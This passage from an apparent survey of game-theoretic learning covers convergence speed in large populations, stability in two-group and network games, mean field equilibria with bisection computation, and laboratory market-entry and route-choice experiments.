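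### How long large populations take

A proof that players eventually reach equilibrium is of little use if getting there takes longer than the game lasts. Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, measure how long play takes to get close to equilibrium and stay there most of the time. Their games have several roles, such as buyer and seller, with N people in each. People revise at random moments, compare their payoff with that of one randomly drawn alternative, and are more likely to switch the larger the gain. From every state of the underlying game, some sequence of individual improvements leads to an equilibrium.

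Such a sequence doesn't guarantee fast convergence. Arieli and Young construct a game with three roles and eight strategies in total in which the time to get near equilibrium grows exponentially with N, even though the game stays the same and its equilibria are easy to find. Convergence is slow because a large population closely follows its smooth average path, which in this game can lead somewhere other than an equilibrium. A finite population eventually escapes, but only when enough people happen to move against the general drift, which becomes far less likely as N grows.

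Shocks that hit many people at once can solve the problem. A communications failure may keep one group from hearing about better options, or a new fee may discourage everyone who uses a certain product from switching. Such shocks slow some people down, but they also move the population off its average path. Arieli and Young prove that if the shocks are sufficiently correlated, the time to get near equilibrium stays below a bound that does not depend on N. The bound can still be large, because it grows exponentially with the number of strategies.

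With one total and falling responses, the smooth path leads quickly to the equilibrium, so a larger population doesn't take longer to get there.

If players move one after another, the number of moves has to grow with the number of players, n, but not much faster. For aggregative games with many players who each have little influence, *Fast convergence of best-reply dynamics in aggregative games* (2018) gives a best-response process that gets close to equilibrium in a quasi-linear number of steps, meaning n times a slowly growing factor such as log n. If one player revises in each step, a thousand players would need only a modest number of turns each. After that, the share of time spent away from approximate equilibrium is exponentially small in n.

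Learning can also be fast when players sometimes choose worse actions by mistake. Under log-linear learning, a standard rule of this kind, the worst-case convergence time is exponential in the number of players. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) modifies the rule for potential games in which payoffs depend only on the aggregate behaviour of a few populations. With this change, the worst-case time grows roughly in proportion to the number of players, even if some leave and others join during learning.

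## Two groups, and networks

In the lake example, everyone responds to the same total. Suppose instead that two villages of equal size share the lake, one fishing in the morning and the other in the evening, and that each village's catch depends only on how much the other fishes. If the morning village fishes m₁ on average, the evening village fishes m₂, and s is 2, then the best amount is 1 − 2m₂ in the morning village and 1 − 2m₁ in the evening village, or zero if that is negative.

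The responses are the same as in the earlier example of one population with two fishing sessions, so the three equilibria are again (1/3, 1/3), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the even equilibrium, everyone earns 1/18. In the uneven ones, the active villagers earn 1/2 and the idle ones earn nothing.

Now let the villagers adjust gradually, each revising once per unit of time on average. While both villages have reason to fish,

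dm₁/dt = 1 − 2m₂ − m₁ and dm₂/dt = 1 − 2m₁ − m₂.

Adding the equations gives d(m₁ + m₂)/dt = 2 − 3(m₁ + m₂). The sum approaches 2/3, and any gap from that value shrinks at rate 3, as it does when everyone responds to one mean. Subtracting them gives

d(m₁ − m₂)/dt = m₁ − m₂,

so any difference between the villages grows at rate 1. The even equilibrium has growth rates of −3 and +1, and the positive one makes it unstable. If the morning village fishes slightly more than 1/3, the evening village cuts back by twice as much, which gives the morning village a reason to fish more still.

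Suppose the villages start at 0.34 and 0.33. After 3.5 mean revision times, they are at about 1/2 and 1/6. From then on the evening village's best response is zero, and after three more revision times the villages are at about 0.93 and 0.01. The village that starts ahead, however slightly, ends up with the lake to itself, and the villages reach the even equilibrium only if they start exactly level.

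For other values of s, the growth rates are −(1 + s) and s − 1, so the even equilibrium is stable only if s is below 1. But in a single population, continuous adjustment converges no matter how steep the response is.

### When a village also crowds itself

A village probably disturbs its own fish as well. Suppose each village responds to a weighted mean of fishing in the two villages, with weight θ on the other village and 1 − θ on its own. If θ = 1/2, both respond to mean fishing across the whole lake, and if θ = 1, they respond only to each other.

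The sum m₁ + m₂ behaves as before whatever θ is. To follow the difference, note that the means to which the villages respond differ by (1 − 2θ)(m₁ − m₂). Their best responses therefore differ by −2 times this, or (4θ − 2)(m₁ − m₂), and

d(m₁ − m₂)/dt = (4θ − 3)(m₁ − m₂).

The difference shrinks to zero if θ is below 3/4 and grows if θ is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4, every division of a total of 2/3 between the villages is an equilibrium. At θ = 0.8, the even equilibrium still exists but is unstable, and one village ends up fishing 5/7 and the other nothing.

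For any steepness s above 1, the even equilibrium, in which both villages behave alike, becomes unstable when the other village's weight exceeds θ = 1/2 + 1/(2s). This threshold is 75 per cent at s = 2 and 51.25 per cent at s = 40.

### Hawks and doves in two groups

The hawk-dove game has the same problem. Playing hawk instead of dove gains 1 − 2x when a share x of opponents are hawks, so a single population settles at half hawks. But suppose there are two groups and animals meet only members of the other group. If slightly more than half of group 1 are hawks, group 2 does better as doves, and group 1 then does better as hawks. Eventually group 1 is all hawks and group 2 is all doves.

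If animals also meet members of their own group, the weight θ is the share of meetings with the other group. The best response in hawk-dove jumps from hawk to dove, so s is infinite and the threshold for θ is 1/2.

When the equilibrium share of hawks isn't 1/2, the split between the groups can also be partial. Suppose hawks gain 0.7 − x. If θ is below 0.5, both groups settle at 70 per cent hawks. If θ is above 0.7, one group is all hawks and the other all doves. If θ is between 0.5 and 0.7, one group is all hawks and the other is mixed. At θ = 0.6, for example, a quarter of the second group plays hawk, so its members face a hawk share of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 and are indifferent.

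Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2016) study this mixture of meetings in *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games*. Under the replicator dynamic, they find three regions, one of which is absent from the usual models with one or two populations. Benndorf and colleagues (2021) extend the analysis to all symmetric two-action games and find ten regions, including some where one group randomises and the other doesn't.

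A theorem by Hofbauer and Sandholm shows that a game can never be strictly stable if members of each group interact only with other groups. The stability inequality adds up products of changes in shares and changes in payoffs. With two groups, each product combines a change in one group's shares with a payoff change caused by the other group. Reversing one group's changes while keeping the other's therefore reverses the sign of every product. If the sum is negative for some changes, it is positive for others, so the inequality can hold only if the sum is always zero.

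The sum is always zero in games where one group's gain is the other's loss, such as matching pennies across two populations. In hawk-dove between two groups, the sum is −4d₁d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the changes in each group's share of hawks, so it is positive whenever the groups move in opposite directions. If people also meet within their own groups, the sum can't be positive when θ is 1/2 or less, so the stability inequality holds up to exactly the value of θ at which the groups start to split.

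For the two villages, however, the inequality is stricter than necessary. When the villages respond only to each other, it fails for every positive s, but gradual adjustment still reaches the even equilibrium when s is below 1.

### Responding to neighbours

In a network, each player responds only to the players to whom they have a link, their neighbours. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, study games in which player i's best response is

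xᵢ = max(0, 1 − δ·(sum of the neighbours' actions)),

where δ measures how strongly one neighbour's action substitutes for one's own. Examples are firms that learn from one another's research and households that benefit from what the people next door provide. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium if

δ < 1/|λ_min|,

where λ_min is the lowest eigenvalue of the network.

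A pattern of small changes in the players' actions gives each player a number, positive for an increase and negative for a decrease. Replacing each player's number with the sum of their neighbours' numbers produces a new pattern. For certain patterns, the new one is the original multiplied by a constant, and that constant is an eigenvalue. If it is negative, every increase becomes a decrease and every decrease becomes an increase.

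Negative eigenvalues matter because players do the opposite of their neighbours. If actions change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, players' responses multiply that change by −δλ. When λ is negative, this factor is positive, so the responses reinforce the change, and they are larger than the change itself if δ|λ| is above 1. Under continuous adjustment, the change grows or shrinks at the rate −(1 + δλ) as long as everyone stays active, so the pattern with the lowest eigenvalue shrinks most slowly or grows fastest.

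Suppose first that all n players are linked to one another. If the numbers in a pattern add up to zero, as when one player is up by 1 and another down by 1, then the numbers of each player's neighbours add up to minus the player's own, so the eigenvalue is −1. The only other eigenvalue is n − 1, for the pattern in which everyone rises by the same amount. Therefore λ_min = −1, and the equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1.

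Now suppose the players form two equal sides, and each player is linked to everyone on the other side and no one on their own. If every action on one side rises by 1 and every action on the other falls by 1, the changes in each player's neighbours' actions sum to −n/2 times the player's own change. Hence λ_min = −n/2, and the equilibrium is unique only if δ is below 2/n.

The network in which everyone is linked corresponds to the single population. The total action of a player's neighbours is n − 1 times their mean action, so the steepness is s = δ(n − 1). The condition δ < 1 becomes s < n − 1, which holds for any given s once there are enough players. The two-sided network corresponds to the villages and has s = δn/2, so the condition is s < 1. At s = 2, the growth rates −(1 + δλ) for the eigenvalues λ = n/2 and λ = −n/2 are −3 and +1.

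The proof of uniqueness uses a potential function like the one for the Cournot firms, which is dome-shaped exactly when δ is below the threshold. Above the threshold, there are always several equilibria in networks where everyone has the same number of links, but there may be only one in other networks. For example, a star in which three players are linked only to a fourth in the centre has a threshold of 0.58, but its equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1. Once δ reaches 1/3, the centre does nothing and the others each do 1.

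Above the threshold, every stable equilibrium has idle players. Except in borderline cases where an idle player is about to become active, stability depends only on the links among active players, again through the lowest eigenvalue. When one village is idle, the active villagers have no links to one another, so nothing can amplify a small change and the outcome is stable for any δ that keeps the other village idle.

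### Where the links go

Stability depends more on where the links go than on how many there are. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players, each with three neighbours. In one, the players form two groups of three, and each player is linked only to the three in the other group, so λ_min is −3 and the even equilibrium is stable up to δ = 1/3. In the other, the players form two triangles, and each player is also linked to one player in the other triangle, so λ_min is −2 and the limit is 1/2. If a player in a triangle does a little more, the other two want to do less. But those two are also neighbours, so each one's cut gives the other a reason to cut less.

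Adding links can therefore make a network less or more stable. In one of their examples, 19 players stand in a circle, each linked to the k nearest. As k rises, |λ_min| tends to grow until it peaks at k = 14, then falls, reaching 1 when everyone is linked.

They apply this to research by firms that can learn from one another. Two towns have four firms each, and each firm already has links to two others in its own town. If every firm gains a link to a firm in the other town, |λ_min| is 3. If only half do and the rest gain another local link, it is about 2.24. For δ between 1/3 and 0.45, research is concentrated in some firms in the first network, while every firm does some in the second. Links across towns make it easier for some firms to rely on the others.

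The eigenvalue condition doesn't require linear responses. *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) derives uniqueness of the equilibrium from the lowest eigenvalue, the strength of the interaction and how sharply payoffs curve in a player's own action, without assuming particular payoff functions.

*Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria* (Bervoets and Faure, 2018) shows that when players on a network with two-way links adjust continuously toward their best responses, the potential rises whenever they are not at an equilibrium. Play therefore doesn't cycle, even when there are several equilibria, and it approaches a connected set of equilibria from any starting point.

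That set may contain more than one equilibrium. If δ = 1 and two players are linked only to each other, they can split one unit in any way, and each split is an equilibrium. A small disturbance moves them from one split to another, so no single split is stable, but the set of all splits is. At δ = 1, at least 99.5 per cent of the 11.7 million different networks with ten players have such a set.

### How long it takes

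The eigenvalue threshold does not directly show how long convergence takes. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study convergence time for the same best responses. In each step, a randomly chosen player switches to a best response, and n steps make a round, so each player revises once per round on average.

Near a stable equilibrium in a large network, the distance to equilibrium is multiplied by about exp(−(1 + δλ)) each round, where λ is the lowest eigenvalue among the active players. The convergence rate, 1 + δλ, is the same as under continuous adjustment and approaches zero as δ approaches the threshold. With two linked players, each response to the other's last move multiplies the gap by δ, and about one such response happens per round. Reducing the gap to a thousandth of its initial size takes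 about 10 rounds at δ = 0.5 and about 690 at δ = 0.99.

Players can also be slow to leave an equilibrium that is only just unstable. Four players arranged in a line can all be active in a stable equilibrium if δ is below 0.618. At δ = 0.62, simulated players stay close to the all-active equilibrium for a long time before one of them drops out.

The most surprising delays come from what Misiak and Dziubiński call reshuffles. In a row of five players, A to E, with δ = 0.99, C can be idle while A and B respond to each other and D and E do the same. Each pair slowly approaches its own equilibrium, in which both members do 1/1.99, or about 0.503. C stays idle while B and D still do slightly more than that, but once they get close enough, 0.99 times their sum falls below 1 and C starts to do a little. B and D then cut back, A and E do more, and the row ends up with A, C and E each doing 1 and the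 others nothing.

Convergence was slow in about a fifth of 10,000 simulated runs on a row of five players. Before a reshuffle, almost no player wants to change their action by more than a tiny amount, so a simulation that stops then would report the wrong outcome. An observer who sees actions stay nearly constant for hundreds of rounds would likewise be wrong to conclude that the players have reached equilibrium.

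One reshuffle can set off another. For any δ between 0.618 and 1, Misiak and Dziubiński join many rows of five to build networks in which the expected time until the final set of active players emerges is arbitrarily long.

The eigenvalues alone don't determine the speed of convergence. A star with four arms has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four players plus a fifth player with no links. The threshold is δ = 1/2 for both, but convergence slows near it only on the ring. On the star, the centre becomes idle at δ = 1/4, so the equilibrium that would lose stability at 1/2 no longer exists by then.

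Convergence seems to be slow only when δ is close to or above the threshold. In the simulations on random networks, play converged quickly when δ was below the threshold. When everyone was linked, convergence slowed only as δ approached 1. With a hundred players and s = 2, the single population has a δ of about 0.02, far below the values at which convergence slowed.

### One-way links

All these results assume that any two players affect each other equally strongly. Many relationships aren't like this, such as when a city pollutes a river and affects the cities downstream but not the ones upstream.

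Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2022), in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, show how one-way links can make best responses cycle. Suppose player 2 responds only to player 1, player 3 only to player 2, and player 1 only to player 3. Each plays 1 minus the action of the player they respond to. Player 1 starts at 1 and the others at 0. Player 3 moves to 1 because player 2 is at 0, and player 1 then drops to 0. Player 2 now moves to 1 because player 1 is at 0, and player 3 drops to 0. Player 1 then returns to 1 and player 2 to 0, which restores the starting position.

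The only equilibrium is for each to do 1/2, and these players never reach it, even though they move one at a time. With two-way links, such a cycle is impossible because each best response raises the potential, but no potential exists here. Smooth adjustment would still converge to the equilibrium in this example, because the swings die out if each player moves only a little at a time.

Cycles can also occur between two players if one gains from the other's activity and the other loses from the first's, as with a parasite and its host. When the host does more, the parasite does more, and the host then does less.

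Bayer and colleagues identify two classes of networks in which one-at-a-time best responses still converge, provided that everyone keeps getting chances to revise. One class consists of networks that become symmetric after a change of units. Suppose player 1 responds to player 2 with a weight of 0.8, and player 2 responds to player 1 with a weight of 0.2. If we measure player 2's action in units half as large, both weights become 0.4, and the rescaled game has a potential. With more players, a single choice of units must equalize the two weights in every pair, and no change of units can make a one-way link mutual.

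The other class consists of networks where, after a suitable change of units, a change in a player's own action matters more to them than the same change by all other players combined. This class includes every network without loops. For example, along a river, the city furthest upstream settles first because no other city affects it, and then each city downstream settles in turn.

### Neighbours who want to differ

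In the simplest anti-coordination game on a network, each player chooses between two actions and wants to do the opposite of most of their neighbours. If the links run both ways, every switch that makes a player differ from more neighbours reduces the number of links between players doing the same thing. This number cannot fall below zero, so one-at-a-time best responses must end at an equilibrium.

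Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, show that an equilibrium also exists if players need different numbers of neighbours to change their minds and some players never change. They replace each player who has an unusual threshold with one who follows the simple majority rule but has extra neighbours who never change. The new player makes the same choices as the original.

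The counting argument fails for one-way links. If three players in a ring each choose between two actions and want to differ from the player before them, at least one always wants to switch. According to *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (2025), whether anti-coordination games have an equilibrium depends strongly on the network's structure, and one-at-a-time best responses can get trapped in cycles even when an equilibrium exists.

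If everyone revises at once, play can end up alternating between two states, as in the lake example. *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (2023) studies how long players take to reach an equilibrium or such a cycle. When it was written, there was no known proof that this time grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

Equilibria in which everybody sticks to one action become rare when some players want to match their neighbours and others want to differ. If a conformist and a rebel respond only to each other, the conformist copies the rebel, the rebel switches, and this repeats forever. The same happens if the rebel also has two neighbours who never change and who take opposite actions, because their influences cancel out. Cao and colleagues prove that a large random network with few links per player almost surely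 contains such a group, and then the whole network has no equilibrium of this kind.

However, one pair of players that keeps switching actions hardly affects the totals. In an approximation for large networks, Cao and colleagues find that the shares of players using each action can keep oscillating only if there are more than 2√(CR) links between conformists and rebels, where C is the number of links among conformists and R is the number among rebels. If C is 100 and R is 400, for example, there must be more than 400 links between the two groups.

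## Players whose state carries over from period to period

So far, an owner who fished too much yesterday could simply fish less today. Real owners are also constrained by what they bought in earlier years, because boats and gear last. Such a player has an individual state, such as capacity, stock or wealth, that carries over between periods. Today's action affects both today's payoff and tomorrow's state, so the player has to plan ahead, and the best plan depends on how crowded the lake will be in later years.

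### Planning against a population that stands still

If there are few players, each might keep track of every rival's state. This soon becomes unmanageable, since ten firms with forty possible capacity levels each can be in about 10^16 combinations of states. In a large population, individual changes average out, so a player can treat the population as constant.

A plan and a population form a mean field equilibrium if they meet two conditions. The plan must be optimal, meaning that no other plan gives a player a higher expected discounted payoff against this population. The population must also be consistent with the plan, meaning that it stays the same when everyone follows the plan. Adlakha and Johari (2010) explain in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* that a player who follows such a plan in a large finite population loses almost nothing by ignoring rivals'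 individual states.

Suppose each owner on the lake has a stock x of gear, which brings in x(1 − s·m) a year when the mean stock is m. Building an amount a of new gear costs a². Half of all gear wears out each year, so next year's stock is x/2 + a. Owners value a payoff next year at two thirds of the same payoff now.

If m stays constant, a unit of new gear earns 1 − s·m next year, half as much the year after, and so on. With discounting, each year's earnings count for a third as much as the previous year's, so the unit is worth

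(1 − s·m) × (2/3) × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 1 − s·m.

Building slightly more costs 2a per unit, so the best plan is to build a = (1 − s·m)/2 every year, or nothing if that is negative. The stock then settles at 2a. If F(m) is the mean stock that the population reaches in the long run when everyone plans for m, then

F(m) = max(0, 1 − s·m).

This is the response from the running example, so the equilibrium mean is again 1/(1 + s).

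Now suppose the owners start elsewhere and each year assume the current mean is permanent. Next year's mean is then m/2 + F(m)/2. This is partial adjustment with λ = 1/2, so at s = 2 the mean settles at 1/3, even though every owner revises every year. Old gear slows the population's adjustment just as owners who don't revise would. If a share δ of the gear wears out each year, the mean settles when δ(1 + s) < 2, so for a given long-run response, longer-lasting gear helps the mean settle.

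### When there is only one equilibrium

*Mean Field Equilibrium* (Light and Weintraub, 2020) gives conditions under which at most one equilibrium exists when players affect one another through a single number, such as average capacity. Each player must have a single best plan. For any fixed value of the number, the population must approach the same long-run distribution of states from every starting point. A higher state now must make a player more likely to be in a high state next period, and a higher value of the number must make this less likely.

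To see why, suppose there were two equilibria, one with a higher number than the other. Two populations start from the same distribution, and each plans for one of the two numbers. After one period, the population facing the higher number is in lower states, and it stays lower in every later period because players in lower states also tend to move to lower states. The higher number therefore leads to a long-run population in lower states, which contradicts the assumption that both were equilibria. So F(m) decreases in m and meets the 45-degree line only once.

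Without the condition on a player's own state, F can rise with the crowd even when crowding is bad for players. Suppose boats are good, worn or broken, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Each year half the good boats become worn, a share q of the worn ones break, and owners replace broken boats with good ones. If crowding raises q from 0.5 to 1, worn boats fare worse and no boat fares better. Yet the fleet's long-run average score rises from 1.2 to 1.25, because more worn boats break and are replaced with good ones. The condition fails here because a broken boat has better prospects than a worn one.

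Light and Weintraub's conditions concern the best plan, which must be worked out before anyone can check them. They derive the conditions from the payoffs for firms that compete in capacity. An extra unit of capacity adds less profit when the industry's total is larger, so firms invest less. Light and Weintraub prove that the equilibrium is unique in this model and in models of product quality, advertising, the reputation of online sellers, and household saving. Uniqueness also lets them predict that a higher cost of investment lowers average capacity, even though the lower average gives each firm a reason to invest more.

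If players respond to several numbers, there may be several equilibria, but no equilibrium can have every number higher than in another equilibrium. Roy and Sabarwal found the same for ordinary games of strategic substitutes.

### Flipping for ever

Even when the equilibrium is unique, the obvious way to compute it can fail. That method is to guess how the population is distributed across states, find the best plan against that distribution, let the population move one period under the plan, and repeat. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2026) gives a very small counterexample. Players are in state 1 or state 2 and make no choices. Whatever their current state, their chance of being in state 1 next period equals the share of the population now in state 2. If a share α is in state 1 this period, 1 − α will be there next period.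 The share in state 1 therefore alternates between α and 1 − α forever, unless it starts at its equilibrium value, 1/2.

Slower updating makes the computation converge in this example. If it moves only a fraction λ of the way each time, the gap from 1/2 is multiplied by 1 − 2λ. But Light points out that slower updating can still fail in steeper versions of the example. Let the chance of moving to state 2 be 1/2 + s(1/2 − y), cut off at 0 and 1, where y is the share already there. The original example has s = 1. The gap is now multiplied by 1 − λ(1 + s), as it was for owners who revise a few at a time, so any fixed λ fails when s is large enough. Moving halfway fails once s reaches 3, and at s = 5 the share ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3. Moving a tenth of the way fails once s reaches 19.

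Light's remedy is bisection. The algorithm starts with an interval that is sure to contain the equilibrium number and tests its midpoint m. It computes the best plan against m, then the long-run population that this plan produces, which gives F(m). If F(m) is below m, it keeps the lower half of the interval, and if F(m) is above m, the upper half.

In the gear example with s = 2, the method starts with the interval from 0 to 1. F(1/2) is 0, which is less than 1/2, so the equilibrium lies below 1/2. F(1/4) is 1/2, so it lies above 1/4. F(3/8) is 1/4, so it lies below 3/8. Ten steps narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length. The steepness of F makes no difference because the method uses only whether F(x) is above or below x.

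Light proves that this method always converges to an equilibrium if the number of individual states is finite, payoffs and transitions are continuous, and each m leads to exactly one long-run population. F does not have to be decreasing, because if it is continuous and its values stay within the interval, the half that the method keeps always contains a crossing. Light adds a small bonus for randomising to prevent jumps where two actions tie. This makes the equilibrium approximate unless the best plan is already unique and continuous. When there are several equilibria, it is unclear in advance which one the method will find.

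Light tests this on an industry in which firms have between 0 and 39 units of capacity. Investment may add a unit, wear may remove one, and the price is 50 minus average capacity. The long-run response F(m) to an average capacity m is 8.91 when m is 8.21, and 8.21 when m is 8.91. Repeatedly replacing m by F(m) ends in this cycle from starting points of 7, 10 and 12. Bisection finds the equilibrium at 8.727. Near it, between 8.70 and 8.75, F(m) changes more than nine times as much as m does.

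Bisection computes an equilibrium but does not describe how players behave. For each candidate value of m, an analyst solves the firms' planning problem and works out where the population would end up if m never changed. The firms never play against the values that the method rejects. Light also gives a version that needs no formulas and learns the best plan by trial and error, but the learning takes place in a simulator that holds m fixed.

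The method also requires m to be a single number. If m consists of two or more numbers, the gap between m and F(m) no longer shows in which direction the equilibrium lies, so Light searches a grid of small triangles, or their counterparts in higher dimensions. With ten intervals for each number, the grid has 11 points for one number, 121 for two and 1,331 for three.

### The Lasry–Lions condition

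The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, who helped to found the theory of mean field games, used a condition that involves no single number and no ranking of states. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, state it for games with finitely many states and actions. Let ν(x, a) be the share of players who are in state x and choose action a, and let r(x, a, ν) be their payoff in that period. The population must not affect how players move between states, and for any two different distributions ν and ν′,

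sum over all x and a of (ν(x, a) − ν′(x, a)) × (r(x, a, ν) − r(x, a, ν′)) < 0.

This inequality defines a strictly stable game, with state-action pairs in place of strategies. Hadikhanloo's *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games* (2017) describes Hofbauer and Sandholm's stable games as population games with monotone costs. In the simplest case, the payoff to each state-action pair falls in proportion to its own share of the population, as on the three beaches.

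The proof of uniqueness uses the fact that, in each of two equilibria ν and ν′, a player can't gain by switching to the plan behind the other. Adding the two resulting inequalities shows that the sum above, totaled over all periods, is zero or positive, which contradicts the condition unless ν and ν′ are the same. The population must not affect transitions, because the proof requires that a player who switches plans pass through the same states with the same probabilities whatever everyone else does.

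The gear example, like the running example, meets only the weak form of the condition, because the sum, −s(m − m′)², is zero when two populations have the same mean. Light and Weintraub write that the Lasry–Lions condition fails in their applications. In their capacity model, the strict form fails for the same reason as in the gear example, but the weak form holds because a higher total never raises the price. The Lasry–Lions condition guarantees a single equilibrium path from each starting population, but different starting populations might still settle at different steady states. Light and Weintraub rule that out and also allow the crowd to affect transitions, but their result works only if populations can be ranked by a single number.

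Guo and Laurière give an example that violates the condition, in which animals protect themselves from predators by gathering in one of several places. Moving the whole herd from place i to place j makes the sum positive, and if two places are equally safe, the herd can gather at either in equilibrium. The condition isn't necessary for uniqueness, though, and *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (2022) proposes two other sufficient conditions.

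### Replaying the whole game

When choices are linked over time, fictitious play has to treat the whole game, from the first period to the last, as one round. Before each round, players average the populations from earlier rounds separately for each period and choose the best complete plan against those averages.

*Learning in Mean Field Games* (2015) was the first work to study such a procedure, for games with a potential. Any limit of the process is an equilibrium, and the process converges if there is only one equilibrium. Hadikhanloo proves convergence under the monotonicity condition, for games without random shocks in which almost every player has exactly one best plan against any population. *Finite mean field games* (2018) treats games with finitely many states and periods, and *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (2020) treats a version in continuous time. More recent algorithms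 also rely on monotonicity, including the one in *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (2026).

The earlier theory of stable games shows why it works. If we treat each complete plan as one strategy, the condition makes the game a stable population game. Guo and Laurière define exploitability as the most a single player could gain by changing plan while the population carries on as before. This is the gap G that falls under the best-response dynamic. Fictitious play follows that dynamic in ever smaller steps, so in its smooth version the gap after n rounds is at most about 1/n of the gap after the first.

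Repeated play of the same game describes commuters better than fishing fleets. Commuters choose when to leave and where to turn, and they start from home again every morning. A fleet owner who has built too much gear over ten years can't go back to the first year and try another plan.

In *Learning Controls in Mean Field Games* (October 2026), Meynard has players average past actions instead of past distributions. If everyone in a crowd walked left in half of the past rounds and right in the other half, players who average distributions expect half the crowd on each side, while players who average actions expect everyone to walk straight ahead. Meynard's version converges to the set of equilibria in games with a potential, even when one random shock hits all players together and when costs depend on others' actions as well as their positions. It requires each player's costs to be convex in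 their own position and action, but not the Lasry–Lions condition, so there may be several equilibria.

Meynard also considers a single planner who controls all the players and tries to minimise the potential by gradient descent, using only its local slope. The planner ends up at an equilibrium of the game, though not necessarily at the potential's lowest point.

### Complements again

Adlakha and Johari study the opposite case, in which a higher population makes higher states and actions more worthwhile. One of their examples is computer security, where protecting a machine is more worthwhile if the machines connected to it are also protected. In what they call myopic learning, players observe the population each period, assume it will stay the same, and follow the plan that is best for it. The owners who took the current mean to be permanent also learned this way.

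Play rises from the bottom as it does in games without states. With continuous payoffs and transitions, play that starts with everyone in the lowest state reaches the smallest equilibrium in which players in higher states take higher actions. Play that starts with everyone in the highest state falls to the largest such equilibrium.

Suppose that gear is worth 3m² − 2m³ per unit, as in the search model with equilibria at 0, 1/2 and 1, instead of 1 − s·m. Next year's mean is then halfway between m and 3m² − 2m³, so it still rises to 1 from any start above 1/2 and falls to 0 from any start below 1/2. Old gear slows the movement but doesn't change where it ends, whereas under substitutes it can determine whether the population settles.

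Adlakha and Johari suggest that the lowest state is a suitable starting point when a better security technology arrives, since few users have yet invested in it. From there, users who learn myopically would stop at the smallest equilibrium, even if another equilibrium would protect them better.

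## What people do in laboratory experiments

Economists and psychologists have tested many of these predictions by paying volunteers to play such games repeatedly. The volunteers sit at computers, can't talk to one another, and earn more if they choose well. These experiments differ from the theory of large populations in two ways. Most groups have between 4 and 20 members, so each person's action noticeably changes the total. Members also usually stay together for a whole session, so they could in principle build reputations or strike bargains.

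### Entering a market

The market entry game has the same structure as the lake with a thousand boats, but with fewer players. In every round, each player decides whether to enter a market whose capacity is usually public. Entering pays more than staying out only if the number of entrants is below the capacity. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran early sessions of a game like this in the 1980s. The number of entrants came so close to the capacity that he wrote it looked like magic to a psychologist.

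Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, also found that total entry quickly matched the capacity in groups of 20, although the players differed considerably in how they made their decisions. Rapoport, Seale and colleagues (1998), in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, report that such differences don't shrink with practice.

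Seale and Olson (2001) report in *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting* that the result holds when players are unequal or unsure of the capacity. Coordination became difficult when the game included legitimation, a term from population ecology for the way early entrants make a new market more credible. Entry by some players then encourages others to enter, as with strategic complements.

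These experiments do not show whether individual players ever settle on one choice. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, point out that earlier sessions were either short or kept changing the capacity. They had groups of six play the same game for 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8, and entering paid 8 + 2(2.1 − m) dollars when m players entered, so two entrants earned $8.20 each and three earned $6.20 each. Players received their payoffs from four randomly chosen rounds.

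In some equilibria, the same two players always enter and the other four always stay out. In another, each player enters with probability 0.22. Duffy and Hopkins proved that two common learning rules lead to the first kind of equilibrium. One is reinforcement learning, in which people favour actions that have earned them high payoffs, and the other is a version of fictitious play with some random error. The equilibrium in which everyone enters at random is unstable, like the even equilibrium between the two villages.

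Duffy and Hopkins ran three sessions at each of three levels of information:

| What players learned after each round | Mean number of entrants in the last 50 rounds, by session | Sessions with the same two entrants throughout the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own payoff | 1.54, 1.86, 2.08 | 0 |
| Also how many players entered | 2.04, 2.32, 2.40 | 0 |
| Also which players entered | 2.00, 2.06, 2.22 | 2 |

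Players given the least information didn't know the payoff formula, or even that they were playing against other people, but the number of entrants still came close to equilibrium.

Individuals took much longer to settle. In one session where players learned how many others entered, the mean number of entrants over the last 50 rounds was 2.04, almost exactly the equilibrium number, but four of the six players each still entered between 44 and 60 per cent of the time.

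These fluctuations lowered payoffs. In every session, the average payoff over the 100 rounds was between $7.47 and $7.85, less than the $8 that everyone would have earned by never entering. In the session just described, an average of 2.13 players entered per round, and the average payoff was $7.65. A steady 2.13 entrants would have given an average of $7.98, so almost all of the loss came from the fluctuations, because rounds with too many entrants cost players more than rounds with too few gained them.

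The players could have earned more than in any equilibrium by taking turns as the only entrant, which would have paid $8.37 a round on average, but no group did so. The chance to bargain silently over many rounds therefore seems to have made little difference here.

Seeing who entered had the largest effect on sorting, although neither learning rule predicts any. In one session, three players competed for the two places in the market, and each earned an average of only $6.20 a round for ten rounds. One eventually gave up, and from round 54 only the other two entered. Duffy and Hopkins suggest that such players may have been building a reputation for entering, but they found no other clear case of this. On a lake with a thousand boats, owners could hardly keep track of one another, so sorting might take longer.

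### Choosing a road

Traffic experiments show the same difference between total and individual behavior. In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007), groups of 18 people chose repeatedly between a main road and a side road with less capacity. In some groups, people learned only their own travel time, while in others they learned the times on both roads.

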